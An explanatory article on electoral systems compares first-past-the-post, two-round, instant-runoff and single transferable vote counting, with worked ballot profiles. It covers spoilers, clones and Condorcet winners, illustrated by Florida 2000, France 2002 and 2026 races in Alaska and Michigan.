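# First-past-the-post, instant-runoff voting and the single transferable vote: spoiler effects, non-monotonicity and the fate of compromise candidates

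## How the three systems turn ballots into winners

First-past-the-post and instant-runoff voting each fill one seat, while the single transferable vote fills several at once. Comparing them is part of social choice theory, the formal study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. The subject goes back to two eighteenth-century French scholars, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who disagreed about who should win when more than two candidates stand. If only two stand, whoever has more than half the votes wins under any of the usual rules, but with three or more, the same voters holding the same opinions can elect different people depending on how officials count the votes.

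To compare rules, theorists start from a ballot profile, which lists every ranking cast in an election and the number of voters who cast it. Voters under first-past-the-post do not rank candidates, so theorists must assume that each voter has a ranking in mind and votes for the candidate at the top. *Voting Methods*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, mostly makes the same assumption of sincere voting and treats strategic voting as a separate topic.

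### First-past-the-post and the two-round system

Under first-past-the-post (FPTP), or plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. The winner needs no fixed share of the vote, so 30 percent can be enough in a four-way race.

The rule is common. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democratic institutions, tracks the voting systems of 217 countries and territories, and International IDEA's *Electoral System Design Database* shows 61 of them using FPTP for all or part of the national legislature. India, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States are among them. Only list proportional representation, in which parties receive seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, is more widespread, with 84. (A country that mixes systems can appear in more than one of these totals.)

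The two-round system begins in the same way, with each voter naming one candidate. A candidate with more than half the votes wins. If nobody has that many, the top two go on to a second vote, and whoever gets more votes wins. France elects its president like this, and so do most countries that elect a president directly, according to the ACE encyclopaedia's *Electing a President*. The constitution of Timor-Leste, reproduced in International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president*, is typical: the second round takes place on the thirtieth day after the first, and only the two leading candidates may stand. Eighteen countries and territories also use two rounds for their legislatures. QoG's *Electoral System for the President* includes in its definition a looser variant, where more than two candidates may contest the second round and the one with the most votes wins, even without a majority.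 From here on, "two-round system" means the version with a top-two second round.

Holding two votes on different days has effects that a ballot profile does not capture. According to ACE, the leading candidates seek endorsements between the rounds from those who have dropped out, and turnout can fall severely. The second round may therefore be decided by a somewhat different set of voters.

### Instant-runoff voting

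Instant-runoff voting (IRV) gets its eliminations out of a single trip to the polls by asking for more information on the ballot. Each voter ranks the candidates. The count then goes as follows:

1. Officials count the first choices. A candidate with more than half of them wins.
2. If nobody has more than half, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices. Each of that candidate's ballots moves to the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race.
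3. Officials count again, and go on eliminating and transferring until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count.

In Alaska's 2026 election for governor, the count ended at the first step because Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had 50.81 percent of first choices in the count of November 13 (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Second choices therefore did not matter. Australian law, however, requires a full distribution of preferences in all 150 districts of the House of Representatives, including the many where the result has long been clear, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Count update* (2025). The extra counting produces statistics on how each district divides between the two main political camps but does not change the winner.

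Rules for handling ties for last place differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version eliminates everyone who ties for last. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) eliminates one of them at random. The difference seldom matters in an election with thousands of voters.

Australians call IRV preferential voting, the British call it the alternative vote, theorists often call it the Hare rule, and Americans call it ranked-choice voting. The American name causes some confusion. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) points out that theorists generally use "ranked-choice voting" for any election in which voters rank candidates, and there are many ways to count rankings.

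IRV is rare for national legislatures. International IDEA lists only Australia and Papua New Guinea as using it. In the United States, Maine and Alaska use it statewide. *Where is ranked choice voting used?*, a list from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for the system, counts 49 US jurisdictions that had adopted ranked ballots by March 2026, a figure that combines IRV and the single transferable vote. In 2024 an attempt to repeal the system in Alaska failed by 743 votes. Alaskans voted on repeal again in November 2026, and Percival reported that unofficial results showed 53.52 percent against it.

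How much does IRV differ from two rounds of voting? With three candidates, not at all, provided that voters come back for the second round with the same opinions. Eliminating the last of three is the same thing as keeping the top two. With four candidates the two systems can part ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 19 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
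|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | B | C | D | A |
| 4 | D | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

In a two-round election, A and B reach the second round with 7 and 5 votes. The three supporters of C prefer A to B and the four supporters of D prefer B to A, so A wins by 10 to 9. Under IRV, only C drops out at first. C's three ballots go to D, who now has 7, leaving B last. B then drops out. B's ballots rank C next, but C is already out, so they go to D, who beats A by 12 to 7. D came third on first choices and so would have missed the second round of a French presidential election, which uses the two-round system.

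The single transferable vote (STV) applies the same method to several seats. Voters rank the candidates, and each candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat. Officials transfer the winners' surplus votes and the eliminated candidates' votes to the voters' next choices until every seat is filled. Ireland and Malta elect their national parliaments by STV. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes the versions that Scotland and some places in New Zealand use for local elections.

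### One election with 100 voters

Most of the comparisons that follow use the same election, with 100 voters and three candidates, L, C and R, who can be thought of as left, center and right.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | L | C | R |
| 13 | C | L | R |
| 14 | C | R | L |
| 37 | R | C | L |

FPTP uses only the first-choice column. R has 37 votes, L has 36 and C has 13 + 14 = 27, so R wins.

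Under IRV, nobody has more than 50 first choices, so C, who has the fewest, drops out. Of C's 27 ballots, 13 go to L, who rises from 36 to 49, and 14 go to R, who rises from 37 to 51 and wins. A two-round election has the same result if everyone turns out again, since L and R are the top two and R wins the second vote by the same margin.

The profile also holds information that none of these counts uses. For any pair of candidates, it is possible to work out who would win if only those two were standing, by checking which of the pair each voter ranks higher:

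| Contest | Votes for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C against L | C: 27 + 37 = 64; L: 36 | C wins |
| C against R | C: 27 + 36 = 63; R: 37 | C wins |
| R against L | R: 37 + 14 = 51; L: 36 + 13 = 49 | R wins |

FPTP ballots could not produce this second table, because it is impossible to tell from the totals 37, 36 and 27 alone whether L's supporters prefer C or R.

### Names for what happened to L, C and R

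C beats each of the others head to head, which makes C the Condorcet winner. L loses to each of the others, heavily to C and by two votes to R, which makes L the Condorcet loser. An election need not have either, because majorities can form a cycle, as Condorcet saw. For example, if one voter ranks A, B, C, a second ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

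The plurality loser is the candidate with the fewest first choices. In the 100-voter election this is C, who is also the Condorcet winner. One candidate can be both because the Condorcet winner is determined by voters' full rankings, not just their first choices. McCune and Wilson note that IRV can elect neither a plurality loser nor a Condorcet loser. The plurality loser is eliminated in the first round, and a Condorcet loser who reached the last round would lose to the one remaining opponent.

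A compromise candidate has few first choices, but most voters prefer that candidate to each main rival. C is a compromise candidate because only 27 voters rank C first and none rank C last. Many Condorcet winners are not compromise candidates in this sense. For example, a candidate with 60 percent of first choices is also a Condorcet winner. A center squeeze occurs when a compromise candidate is eliminated because rivals on both sides have taken first choices, as happens to C here under IRV.

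People use the word "spoiler" in several ways. Here it means a losing candidate whose removal from every ballot, with all other rankings unchanged, changes who wins. In the 100-voter election, C and L both lose. If C is removed, R still wins, beating L by 51 to 49, so C is not a spoiler. If L is removed, the 36 voters who ranked L first now have C first, and C beats R by 63 to 37, so L is a spoiler. These results are the same under FPTP and IRV.

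This definition takes the ballots as cast and ignores how a campaign without L might have changed some voters' minds. It also removes one candidate at a time, as does *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022), which notes that definitions vary. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* uses a broader test that allows any set of losing candidates to be removed together. Under that test, an election can have a spoiler effect even when no single loser is a spoiler.

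Informally, a voting system is monotonic if gaining support never hurts a candidate and losing support never helps one. R wins the 100-voter election under IRV, so monotonicity requires that R still win if some voters move R higher in their rankings and change nothing else. Likewise, L, who loses, should not win because some voters moved L down. A no-show failure occurs when a group of voters would get a result they prefer by not voting.

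### Ballots that leave candidates out

All 100 voters above rank all three candidates. Real voters often do not, and the rules on this vary. *Preferential Voting Systems*, a guide from the council of Australian and New Zealand election authorities (ECANZ), calls the system used for Australia's House of Representatives full preferential voting. Voters must number every candidate, and the winner ends up with more than half of all valid votes. In Alaska, voters may rank just one candidate or as many as the ballot offers.

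If voters may leave some candidates unranked, some ballots will become exhausted, meaning that they rank none of the candidates still in the count and play no further part in it. Under Maine's election law, a ballot is also exhausted if the voter gives two candidates the same rank at the point where the count needs a single name, or skips two or more rankings in a row before the next usable one (Maine Legislature, *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*).

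Exhausted ballots can decide an election. Suppose ten of the fourteen voters who rank C, then R, then L had ranked only C. After C's elimination, L still has 49 votes, but R has only 37 + 4 = 41, and the other ten ballots are exhausted. L wins with 49 of the 90 remaining votes, a majority of those but not of the 100 ballots cast.

Head-to-head counts also need a convention for short ballots. The usual one, which Brubach and colleagues state, is to treat all the candidates a voter left out as tied below those the voter ranked. A ballot that ranks only C therefore counts for C against both L and R, and for nobody in the contest between L and R. With the ten short ballots, C still beats L by 64 to 36 and R by 63 to 37, while L now beats R by 49 to 41. A ballot that ranks L first, C second and nobody third is equivalent to one that ranks R third, so leaving out only the last candidate makes no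 difference.

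## How a third candidate changes the result under first-past-the-post

Under FPTP, each voter can choose only one candidate, so candidates who appeal to the same voters split the vote. Vote splitting can give the seat to the candidate most voters like least. Suppose there are 230 voters and three candidates, A, S and R. A and S have similar politics, and R opposes both.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
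|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | R | A | S |
| 90 | A | S | R |
| 40 | S | A | R |

R wins with 100 votes to A's 90 and S's 40, although 130 of the 230 voters put R last. Head to head, R loses to A by 130 to 100 and to S by the same score, so the winner is the Condorcet loser. A, who also beats S by 190 to 40, is the Condorcet winner. (IRV would eliminate S, move those 40 ballots to A and elect A.)

S is a spoiler because A would win by 130 to 100 if S were removed from every ballot. A is a spoiler too, because the same 130 voters would elect S if A were removed. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) describes this mutual case, in which each of two candidates could have won if the other had withdrawn. It sounds odd to call A a spoiler when nearly everyone prefers A to S, and some theorists use a narrower test. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, object to a spoiler only when more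 voters prefer the candidate it kept from winning than prefer the spoiler. By that test, only S spoils the election.

More candidates can make the result worse. In a field of ten, a candidate whom almost nine-tenths of the voters rank last can win.

A spoiler can have very few votes if the race is close. Removing a candidate adds at most that candidate's votes to anyone else's total, so a spoiler must have more votes than the winner's lead. Suppose that g of the removed candidate's voters prefer the runner-up and b prefer the winner. The runner-up overtakes the winner if g − b is greater than the lead. If the lead is a single vote, a candidate with two supporters can be a spoiler, provided both prefer the runner-up.

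### Florida in 2000

The 2000 US presidential election was decided in Florida. According to the Federal Election Commission's official *2000 Presidential General Election Results by State*, the Republican George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes in the state and the Democrat Al Gore received 2,912,253, a difference of 537 out of almost six million. Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488. If all of Nader's voters had still voted but had chosen between Bush and Gore, Gore would have needed only 50.3 percent of them to win the state and the presidency.

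The presidential vote alone does not show whether Gore would have got Nader's votes, but Florida ballots also recorded votes in other races, including those for the Senate, state offices and judges. In *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, Herron and Lewis (2006) used electronic records of about three million complete ballots from ten counties, including 48,238 cast for Nader. They used each group's votes in the other races to estimate its position on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They then divided Nader's voters between Gore and Bush in the same proportions as other voters at the same position.

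Herron and Lewis estimate that about 61 percent of Nader's Florida voters would have chosen Gore if Nader had not run in the 2000 presidential election. Nader's voters were much less loyal to the Democrats than Gore's were. In the Senate race, 47 percent of them voted for the Democrat and 27 percent for the Republican, while 86 percent of Gore's voters chose the Democrat. In three statewide party contests, 18 percent of Nader's voters picked the Democrat every time and 15 percent picked the Republican every time. Herron and Lewis conclude that Nader cost Gore the presidency, but only because Florida was so close.

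The ten counties behind the 61 percent leaned Democratic, so Herron and Lewis treat 60 percent as a maximum for the state, and a maximum does not by itself show that Gore would have won. By their estimates, Gore would have gained a net 10,117 votes from Nader's election-day voters in those counties and 794 from his absentee voters. To cancel that, the other 49,250 Nader voters in Florida would have had to prefer Bush by more than 60 to 40. This seems unlikely, because Gore's estimated share was at least 51 percent in each of the ten counties.

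In exit polls, 33 percent of Nader's voters said they would have stayed at home if he had not run. Herron and Lewis doubt this, because Nader's voters filled in the rest of the ballot about as fully as other voters did. Even if a third had stayed at home, Gore would have made a net gain of about 7,000 votes in the ten counties, assuming the abstainers' preferences were split like those of the rest.

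More seriously, the method infers a presidential preference from votes in other contests. Someone who voted for a Republican treasurer may still have disliked Bush. Herron and Lewis repeated the calculation in two ways that do not need the party line and got 61 and 57.5 percent, but both versions make the same inference. The national exit poll asked Nader's voters for a second choice. Only 264 gave a usable answer, and the resulting range for Gore was 59 to 78 percent, so if anything the ballot method may understate his support.

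Factors other than Nader's candidacy could also have caused Gore's 537-vote defeat in Florida. Palm Beach County's "butterfly" ballot, which listed names on two facing pages with one column of punch holes between them, led some Gore supporters to vote for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party by mistake. Herron and Lewis put Gore's net loss from the ballot at 2,176 votes or more. They also count the Socialist Workers candidate, James Harris, who received 562 votes, among those who cost Gore the state. That claim is too strong, because Harris was a spoiler only if at least 550 of his voters preferred Gore to Bush.

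Winning New Hampshire would also have given Gore the presidency. Because Bush won the state by 7,211 votes and Nader received 22,198, Gore would have needed about 66 percent of Nader's voters, a larger share than Herron and Lewis found for him in Florida.

### How voters and parties adapt

In the 230-voter election, if eleven of S's supporters vote for A instead, A beats R by 101 votes to 100. This is tactical voting, which means voting for a candidate other than one's favourite to keep out someone worse. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in 1954 that voters do not want to waste their votes and will therefore usually vote for one of the two front-runners. Later mathematical models give the same result if voters care only about who wins.

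It is hard to measure how many people vote tactically, because researchers must know whom each voter truly preferred. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) reports that survey estimates are usually below 20 percent. A comparison of the two votes that Germans cast, one for a party list and one for a local candidate, suggests about a third. Surveys can overstate tactical voting when people falsely report voting for the winner, and understate it when people adjust their stated preference to match their vote.

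Pons and Tricaud avoided the problem by comparing results with and without a third candidate. French parliamentary and local elections use the looser variant of two-round voting, in which the top two candidates advance along with anyone else whose first-round votes equal at least 12.5 percent of registered citizens. The second round is in effect an FPTP election. Districts where the third candidate just reached the threshold are otherwise much like those where the candidate just missed it, so any difference in their results probably comes from the extra candidate on the ballot.

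With a third candidate in the race, the top two lost votes equal to 6.9 percent of registered citizens, and the leader who was politically closer to the third candidate lost more. If everyone had voted tactically, a third candidate with little chance would hardly have mattered. In elections where the third candidate stood to the left or right of both leaders and had little hope of winning, the extra candidacy caused the closer leader's defeat 19.2 percent of the time. Pons and Tricaud argue that in most of these cases the defeated leader was probably the Condorcet winner. These voters knew the first-round results from a week earlier, so they had better information than most FPTP voters. Tactical voting therefore does not remove the spoiler problem, though these figures don't show how often spoilers occur elsewhere under FPTP.

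Parties can coordinate more easily than voters can. In the French elections, third candidates from the same political camp as one of the leaders nearly always withdrew under an agreement between the parties, while those from a different camp seldom did.

Candidates without such an agreement withdraw for various reasons. Mike Duggan, a former mayor of Detroit and a longtime Democrat, ran for governor of Michigan in 2026 as an independent. He left the race in May, writing that he had not entered it "to be a spoiler", according to Bridge Michigan's *Mike Duggan ends independent campaign for Michigan governor*. Michigan Public's *Duggan ends campaign for Michigan governor* (2026) reported that he saw no likely path to victory and said Democrats who might have backed him were rallying to their party out of anger at Washington. In November the Democrat, Jocelyn Benson, won by nearly 11 points (The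 Mining Journal's *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor’s race* (2026)), but that margin doesn't show what would have happened if Duggan had stayed in the race.

A primary, in which a party's supporters choose its nominee, is meant to settle such problems before the general election. A and S would compete for one nomination, and the winner would face R alone. But if the primary also uses FPTP, votes can split there too. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) gives a possible example in the 2016 Republican presidential primary, which Donald Trump won although John Kasich may have satisfied more voters.

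Mallory McMorrow's withdrawal from Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary turned a three-way contest into a choice between a moderate and a progressive. ABC News' *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign* (2026) cites a person with direct knowledge who named outside spending on behalf of a rival as the main reason. Vote splitting apparently had little to do with her decision, but her withdrawal prevented it.

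This makes spoilers hard to count. Suppose 30 of S's 40 supporters vote for A. The official result is then A 120, R 100 and S 10, and S appears to have had little support and made no difference. The 30 tactical votes look just like sincere votes for A. If S withdraws or loses a primary to A, S has no recorded votes at all. So a list of the elections in which a minor candidate's vote exceeded the winner's lead misses every case where voters or parties saw the danger and acted on it. It also includes many elections in which the minor candidate did not change the result, as Harris probably did not in Florida.

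### What first-past-the-post gets right

Voting theorists have a low opinion of FPTP. *Conquering the Multiverse* mentions a 2010 poll of 22 experts, none of whom approved of FPTP. But FPTP has two easily proved guarantees that IRV lacks.

First-past-the-post is monotonic, meaning that a winner cannot lose by moving up in voters' rankings. Suppose W wins, and some voters then rank W higher and change nothing else. Only first choices count, so a ballot's vote changes only if W moves into first place, in which case W gains one vote and the previous first choice loses one. W's total cannot fall and no rival's total can rise, so W still wins. The same reasoning in reverse shows that a loser cannot win by dropping in the rankings. An additional vote for W cannot make W lose either, because it raises W's total by one and leaves the others unchanged.

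First-past-the-post also guarantees that voting sincerely never gives a voter a worse result than staying at home. The extra ballot adds one vote to the voter's favourite and none to anyone else, so either the winner stays the same or the favourite wins.

The argument also holds for groups, even when their members disagree. Suppose W wins if the group stays at home and X wins if it votes. X must have gained on W, so at least one member voted for X. That member ranks X first and cannot prefer W. The members therefore cannot all prefer the result of not voting, and no-show failures cannot occur. Both proofs still hold when a fixed rule breaks ties.

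The guarantee only compares voting with not voting, so a sincere vote may not be the best one available. In the 230-voter election, R wins whether S's 40 supporters vote for S or stay at home, but A, whom they prefer to R, wins if they vote for A.

Only first choices count under first-past-the-post (FPTP), so a candidate gets no benefit from being ranked second. Suppose 100 voters choose among X, Y, Z and M. X is the first choice of 40, Y of 35 and Z of 25, and all 100 rank M second. Head-to-head, M would beat X by 60 to 40, Y by 65 to 35 and Z by 75 to 25, so M is the Condorcet winner. Under FPTP, X wins with 40 votes and M gets none.

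In principle, the 60 voters who prefer M to X could elect M by all voting for M tactically. But each would need to know that the others would do the same. Pons and Tricaud note that voters coordinate in this way largely by looking at how candidates placed in earlier elections, and M would have come last with no votes.

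## Why instant-runoff voting resists minor and similar candidates

Candidates with very little support and candidates who closely resemble a rival cause trouble under first-past-the-post, but instant-runoff voting (IRV) protects against both. In the 230-voter election above, S fits both descriptions, and A wins under IRV whether or not S stands. The protection does not depend on the particular numbers in this example.

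### Candidates in last place

The plurality loser, who has the fewest first choices, cannot be a spoiler under IRV unless there is a tie for last place. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the plurality loser first and move each of that candidate's ballots to the next name on it. Crossing the candidate off every ballot before the count would produce the same totals, and therefore the same winner. If a candidate W has a majority at the start, crossing off a rival cannot reduce W's votes or increase the number of ballots, so W still has a majority.

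With three candidates, this leaves only one possible spoiler, the candidate who loses the last round, as L does in the 100-voter election. That candidate must have more than a quarter of the first choices, because the winner has at most half (otherwise there would be no second round) and the spoiler has more than half of the rest. Sarah Palin was such a spoiler in Alaska's 2022 special election. Under FPTP, a candidate with only two votes can be a spoiler.

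With four or more candidates, a spoiler can be weaker. Suppose W has 45 first choices, Y 20, S 18 and D 17. D's supporters rank W second, S's supporters rank D second, and Y's supporters prefer D to W. IRV eliminates D, and W wins with 62 votes. Without S, D would start with 35 votes, Y would be eliminated instead, and D would beat W by 55 to 45. S is therefore a spoiler despite having only one more first choice than D, who finished last.

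Unlike FPTP, IRV never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose head-to-head against every other candidate. Such a candidate would lose the final round between two candidates. They also could not win a majority while three or more candidates remain, because that majority would rank them above everyone else still in the race, so they would win those head-to-head contests.

McCune and Wilson note that under some versions of the rules, this guarantee can fail when candidates tie. If officials eliminate everyone who ties for last, a candidate with 40 first choices beats two rivals with 30 each, even if all 60 of the rivals' supporters rank the winner last.

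### Clones

Tideman (1987) begins *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with an election for class treasurer that he ran in when he was twelve. His only opponent was Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

His paper calls a group of two or more candidates, but not the whole field, clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. Michelle and Charlotte are clones if each girl's supporters ranked the other second. A and S in the 230-voter election are clones too. The definition concerns only rankings, so two candidates with identical policies are not clones if even one voter ranks somebody else between them.

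A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether the group wins or, when the group loses, which outsider wins. The removal may change which member of the group wins. FPTP fails this test, since Michelle would have won by 23 to 13 without Charlotte.

IRV passes it, apart from ties. To see why, compare a count in which several clones stand with one in which only a single clone does. While several clones remain, the next candidate to drop out is either a clone or an outsider:

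- If it is a clone, all of that clone's ballots move to other clones, because no outsider comes between them in any ranking. The group keeps its ballots and the outsiders' totals do not change.
- If it is an outsider, that outsider has fewer votes than any one clone, and so fewer than the whole group. The same outsider would also drop out next if only one clone were standing.

When only one clone is left, it has all the group's ballots, and from then on the two counts are identical.

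Exact clones almost never occur in an election with thousands of voters, but the result is fairly robust. If k ballots break the pattern, they can change each candidate's total by at most k at a given stage, so they can change the outcome only if some elimination was within 2k votes. Short ballots are a bigger problem. If many of S's supporters rank only S, their ballots are exhausted when S is eliminated and do not transfer to A.

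Tideman considers clone independence an attractive property of IRV, but he thinks IRV has serious shortcomings because it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner and is not monotonic. He proposes a different rule that avoids both problems.

### France in 2002

Clones can change the winner under the two-round system because it eliminates everyone except the top two at once. Suppose 40 of 100 voters support one group, 32 support B and 28 support D, and D's supporters prefer the group to B. If the group has one candidate, that candidate leads the first round and beats B by 68 to 32 in the second. If it has three clones, with 15, 13 and 12 votes, the second round is between B and D. Under IRV, two of the clones would drop out first, leaving the third with 40 votes. D would drop out next, and the remaining clone would beat B by 68 to 32.

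Something similar may have happened in the French presidential election of 2002, which had sixteen candidates. Most observers expected President Jacques Chirac, of the centre-right, to face the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, in the second round, but Jospin came third, behind Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front.

| Candidate | First-round vote (percent) |
|---|---|
| Jacques Chirac | 19.88 |
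| Jean-Marie Le Pen | 16.86 |
| Lionel Jospin | 16.18 |
| Arlette Laguiller (Trotskyist) | 5.72 |
| Jean-Pierre Chevènement (left-wing nationalist) | 5.33 |
| Noël Mamère (Greens) | 5.25 |
| Olivier Besancenot (Trotskyist) | 4.25 |
| Robert Hue (Communist) | 3.37 |
| Christiane Taubira (Left Radical) | 2.32 |
| Daniel Gluckstein (Trotskyist) | 0.47 |

In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, the seven smaller left-wing candidates won 26.71 percent of the vote between them. Jospin missed the second round by 194,600 votes, and Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82 percent.

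Taubira, whose party belonged to Jospin's governing coalition, received 660,447 votes. If she had not run, Jospin would have needed to gain about 30 more of every 100 of those votes than Le Pen did to finish ahead of him. That is plausible, though some of her voters might have chosen another left-wing candidate or stayed at home. French ballots record no second choices, so nobody can check. The left-wing candidates were also not clones, since a Trotskyist's supporters did not necessarily prefer Jospin next.

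Under IRV, all seven would have been eliminated, and their ballots transferred to other candidates, before Jospin or Le Pen could be eliminated. Jospin would probably have overtaken Le Pen, but the first-round totals are not enough to determine whether he would then have beaten Chirac.

### Why adding a second choice is safe

IRV can resist vote splitting only if voters rank more than one candidate. Under IRV, adding a lower choice to a ballot never hurts a candidate ranked above it, a property theorists call later-no-harm. This matters because some voters may worry that a second choice will count against their first.

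Under instant-runoff voting, a ballot counts for the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. Officials don't consider a voter's second choice until the first has been eliminated, so the second choice can't hurt the first. Likewise, no lower choice can hurt a candidate ranked above it.

Rules that use lower rankings from the start usually lack this property. The Borda count, for example, gives each candidate in a three-way race two points for a first choice and one for a second. Suppose 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. A gets 102 points and B gets 51 + 98 = 149, so B wins, although a majority ranked A first. If A's supporters leave B off their ballots and unranked candidates get no points, A wins by 102 to 98.

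One drawback of reading ballots in this order is that IRV can ignore a second choice that many voters share. In the 100-voter election, all 73 supporters of L and R rank C second, and IRV never uses those second choices. Later-no-harm also doesn't mean that a sincere ranking is always a voter's best option. If five of L's supporters had ranked C first, L would have been eliminated with 31 votes to C's 32, and C, whom they prefer to R, would have won.

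### Weak winners that IRV still allows

A candidate can be weak without being the plurality loser or the Condorcet loser. McCune and Wilson examined how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates by four other definitions. Three of these can be worked out from ballots:

- The Borda loser has the fewest points under the Borda count.
- The Bucklin loser has the fewest first and second choices combined, unless somebody has a majority of first choices, in which case it is the candidate with the fewest first choices. The name comes from a voting method that several US cities once used.
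- The third is the candidate with the most last-place rankings.

The fourth is the candidate with the least social utility, meaning the one farthest from the voters on average in a simulation that gives everyone a political position.

McCune and Wilson used records from 401 American elections and 325 Australian ones. Most of the elections had more than three candidates, so they ran the IRV count until three were left. They also filled in ballots that ranked only one of the three, using the preferences of voters who had the same first choice but ranked more.

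| IRV elected the candidate with | United States (401) | Australia (325) |
|---|---|---|
| the fewest Borda points | 1 | 1 |
| the fewest first and second choices | 9 | 11 |
| the most last places | 11 | 19 |

These outcomes are rare, and the figures depend heavily on the filled-in ballots. Without them, IRV elected the Bucklin loser in only two American elections and no Australian ones. Counting last places is also a questionable test of weakness, because a candidate ranked first by 51 percent of voters and last by 49 percent may well have the most last places.

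One of the two American cases was a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council. When three candidates remained, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037 despite having the fewest first and second choices combined. Head to head, Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah and Worlobah beat Arab. Because each candidate lost to one of the others, it is hard to say who was weakest.

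In the simulations, IRV usually elected a weak candidate in less than 5 percent of elections. If voters and candidates lie on a single left-right line and everyone ranks all three candidates by distance, it never elects the Bucklin loser or the candidate with the most last places. Weak candidates win more often when voters are sharply polarized. In one model with two political dimensions and opposing clusters on each, IRV elected the Borda loser in 12.08 percent of elections. When about a third of the voters ranked only one candidate, it elected the candidate with the least social utility in 21.2 percent.

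FPTP generally does much worse than IRV on social utility. In polarized electorates, it is sometimes better at avoiding the Borda loser, the candidate with the fewest Borda points. In these electorates, two candidates often split one camp while the third has the other camp to itself. The third then wins under FPTP and has enough first choices not to be the Borda loser.

### Alaska's Senate race in 2026

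In November 2026, minor candidates drew attention in both of Alaska's congressional races. In the Senate race, the Republican incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan, faced a retired teacher named Dan J. Sullivan. Republicans alleged that the teacher was in the race to confuse voters. Bohrer (2026) reported in *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat* that the Democratic candidate, Mary Peltola, faced allegations that members of her team had helped recruit the teacher, and that she denied any involvement.

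In the certified count, Peltola received 144,486 votes, the senator 131,965 and the teacher 4,765 (Gooding, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, 2026). Peltola's share was 50.14 percent (Alaska Beacon, *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results*, 2026), so she won on first choices alone.

The teacher came last among the named candidates, behind another Republican, Gerald Heikes, who had about 6,200 votes. He therefore could not have been a spoiler under IRV, but he would not have been one under FPTP either, since Peltola led by 12,521 votes, more than he and Heikes received together. The totals do not support the claim in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* (Hutchinson, 2026) that IRV blunted the effect of his candidacy. Hutchinson writes for FairVote, which campaigns for IRV.

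The system might have mattered in a closer race. On election night, Peltola led by only 637 votes, and the teacher had about 3,600 (Hanson, 2026, *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska’s bigger spoiler*).

The two Sullivans were not clones, despite sharing a name. Using the state's ballot records, Hutchinson found that 34 percent of the teacher's voters ranked Peltola above the senator, 23 percent ranked the senator above Peltola and 43 percent ranked neither. Transferring the teacher's ballots to their next choices would therefore have increased Peltola's lead.

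The proofs above don't cover voters who mistakenly mark the wrong Sullivan. If they rank the senator second, their votes transfer to him once the teacher is eliminated, but if they rank nobody else, IRV cannot correct the mistake. The Justice Department wanted to investigate such errors and later dropped its attempt to block certification. Even with all the teacher's votes, the senator would have had 136,730, well short of Peltola's total.

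### Alaska's House race in 2026

The House race did go to a ranked count. The Republican incumbent, Nick Begich, faced Bill Hill, an independent endorsed by the state Democratic Party. The only registered Democrat on the ballot, Eric Hafner, was serving a 20-year sentence in a federal prison in New York. Begich received 47.5 percent of first choices and Hill 41.7 percent, according to *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), also published by FairVote. Begich won the official last round by 51.35 to 48.65 percent.

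Hanson (2026), in *The Alaska Race That’s Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*, published a round-by-round estimate a few days earlier, when about 97 percent of the votes were in:

| Stage of the count | Begich | Hill | Hafner | McDermott (Libertarian) | Newly exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 133,602 | 116,821 | 21,798 | 7,427 | – |
| After write-ins drop out | 133,641 | 116,906 | 21,821 | 7,460 | 249 |
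| After McDermott drops out | 135,665 | 118,967 | 22,737 | – | 2,459 |
| After Hafner drops out | 137,235 | 129,237 | – | – | 10,897 |

Hafner was not a spoiler under the definition used here. If he is removed from every ballot, McDermott still cannot catch Hill, even with all of Hafner's votes. The last round is therefore still between Begich and Hill, and each ballot counts for the same person as before. Hafner was not a spoiler under FPTP either. Without him, Hill would have gained at most 10,270 first choices and reached about 127,000, while Begich already had 133,602.

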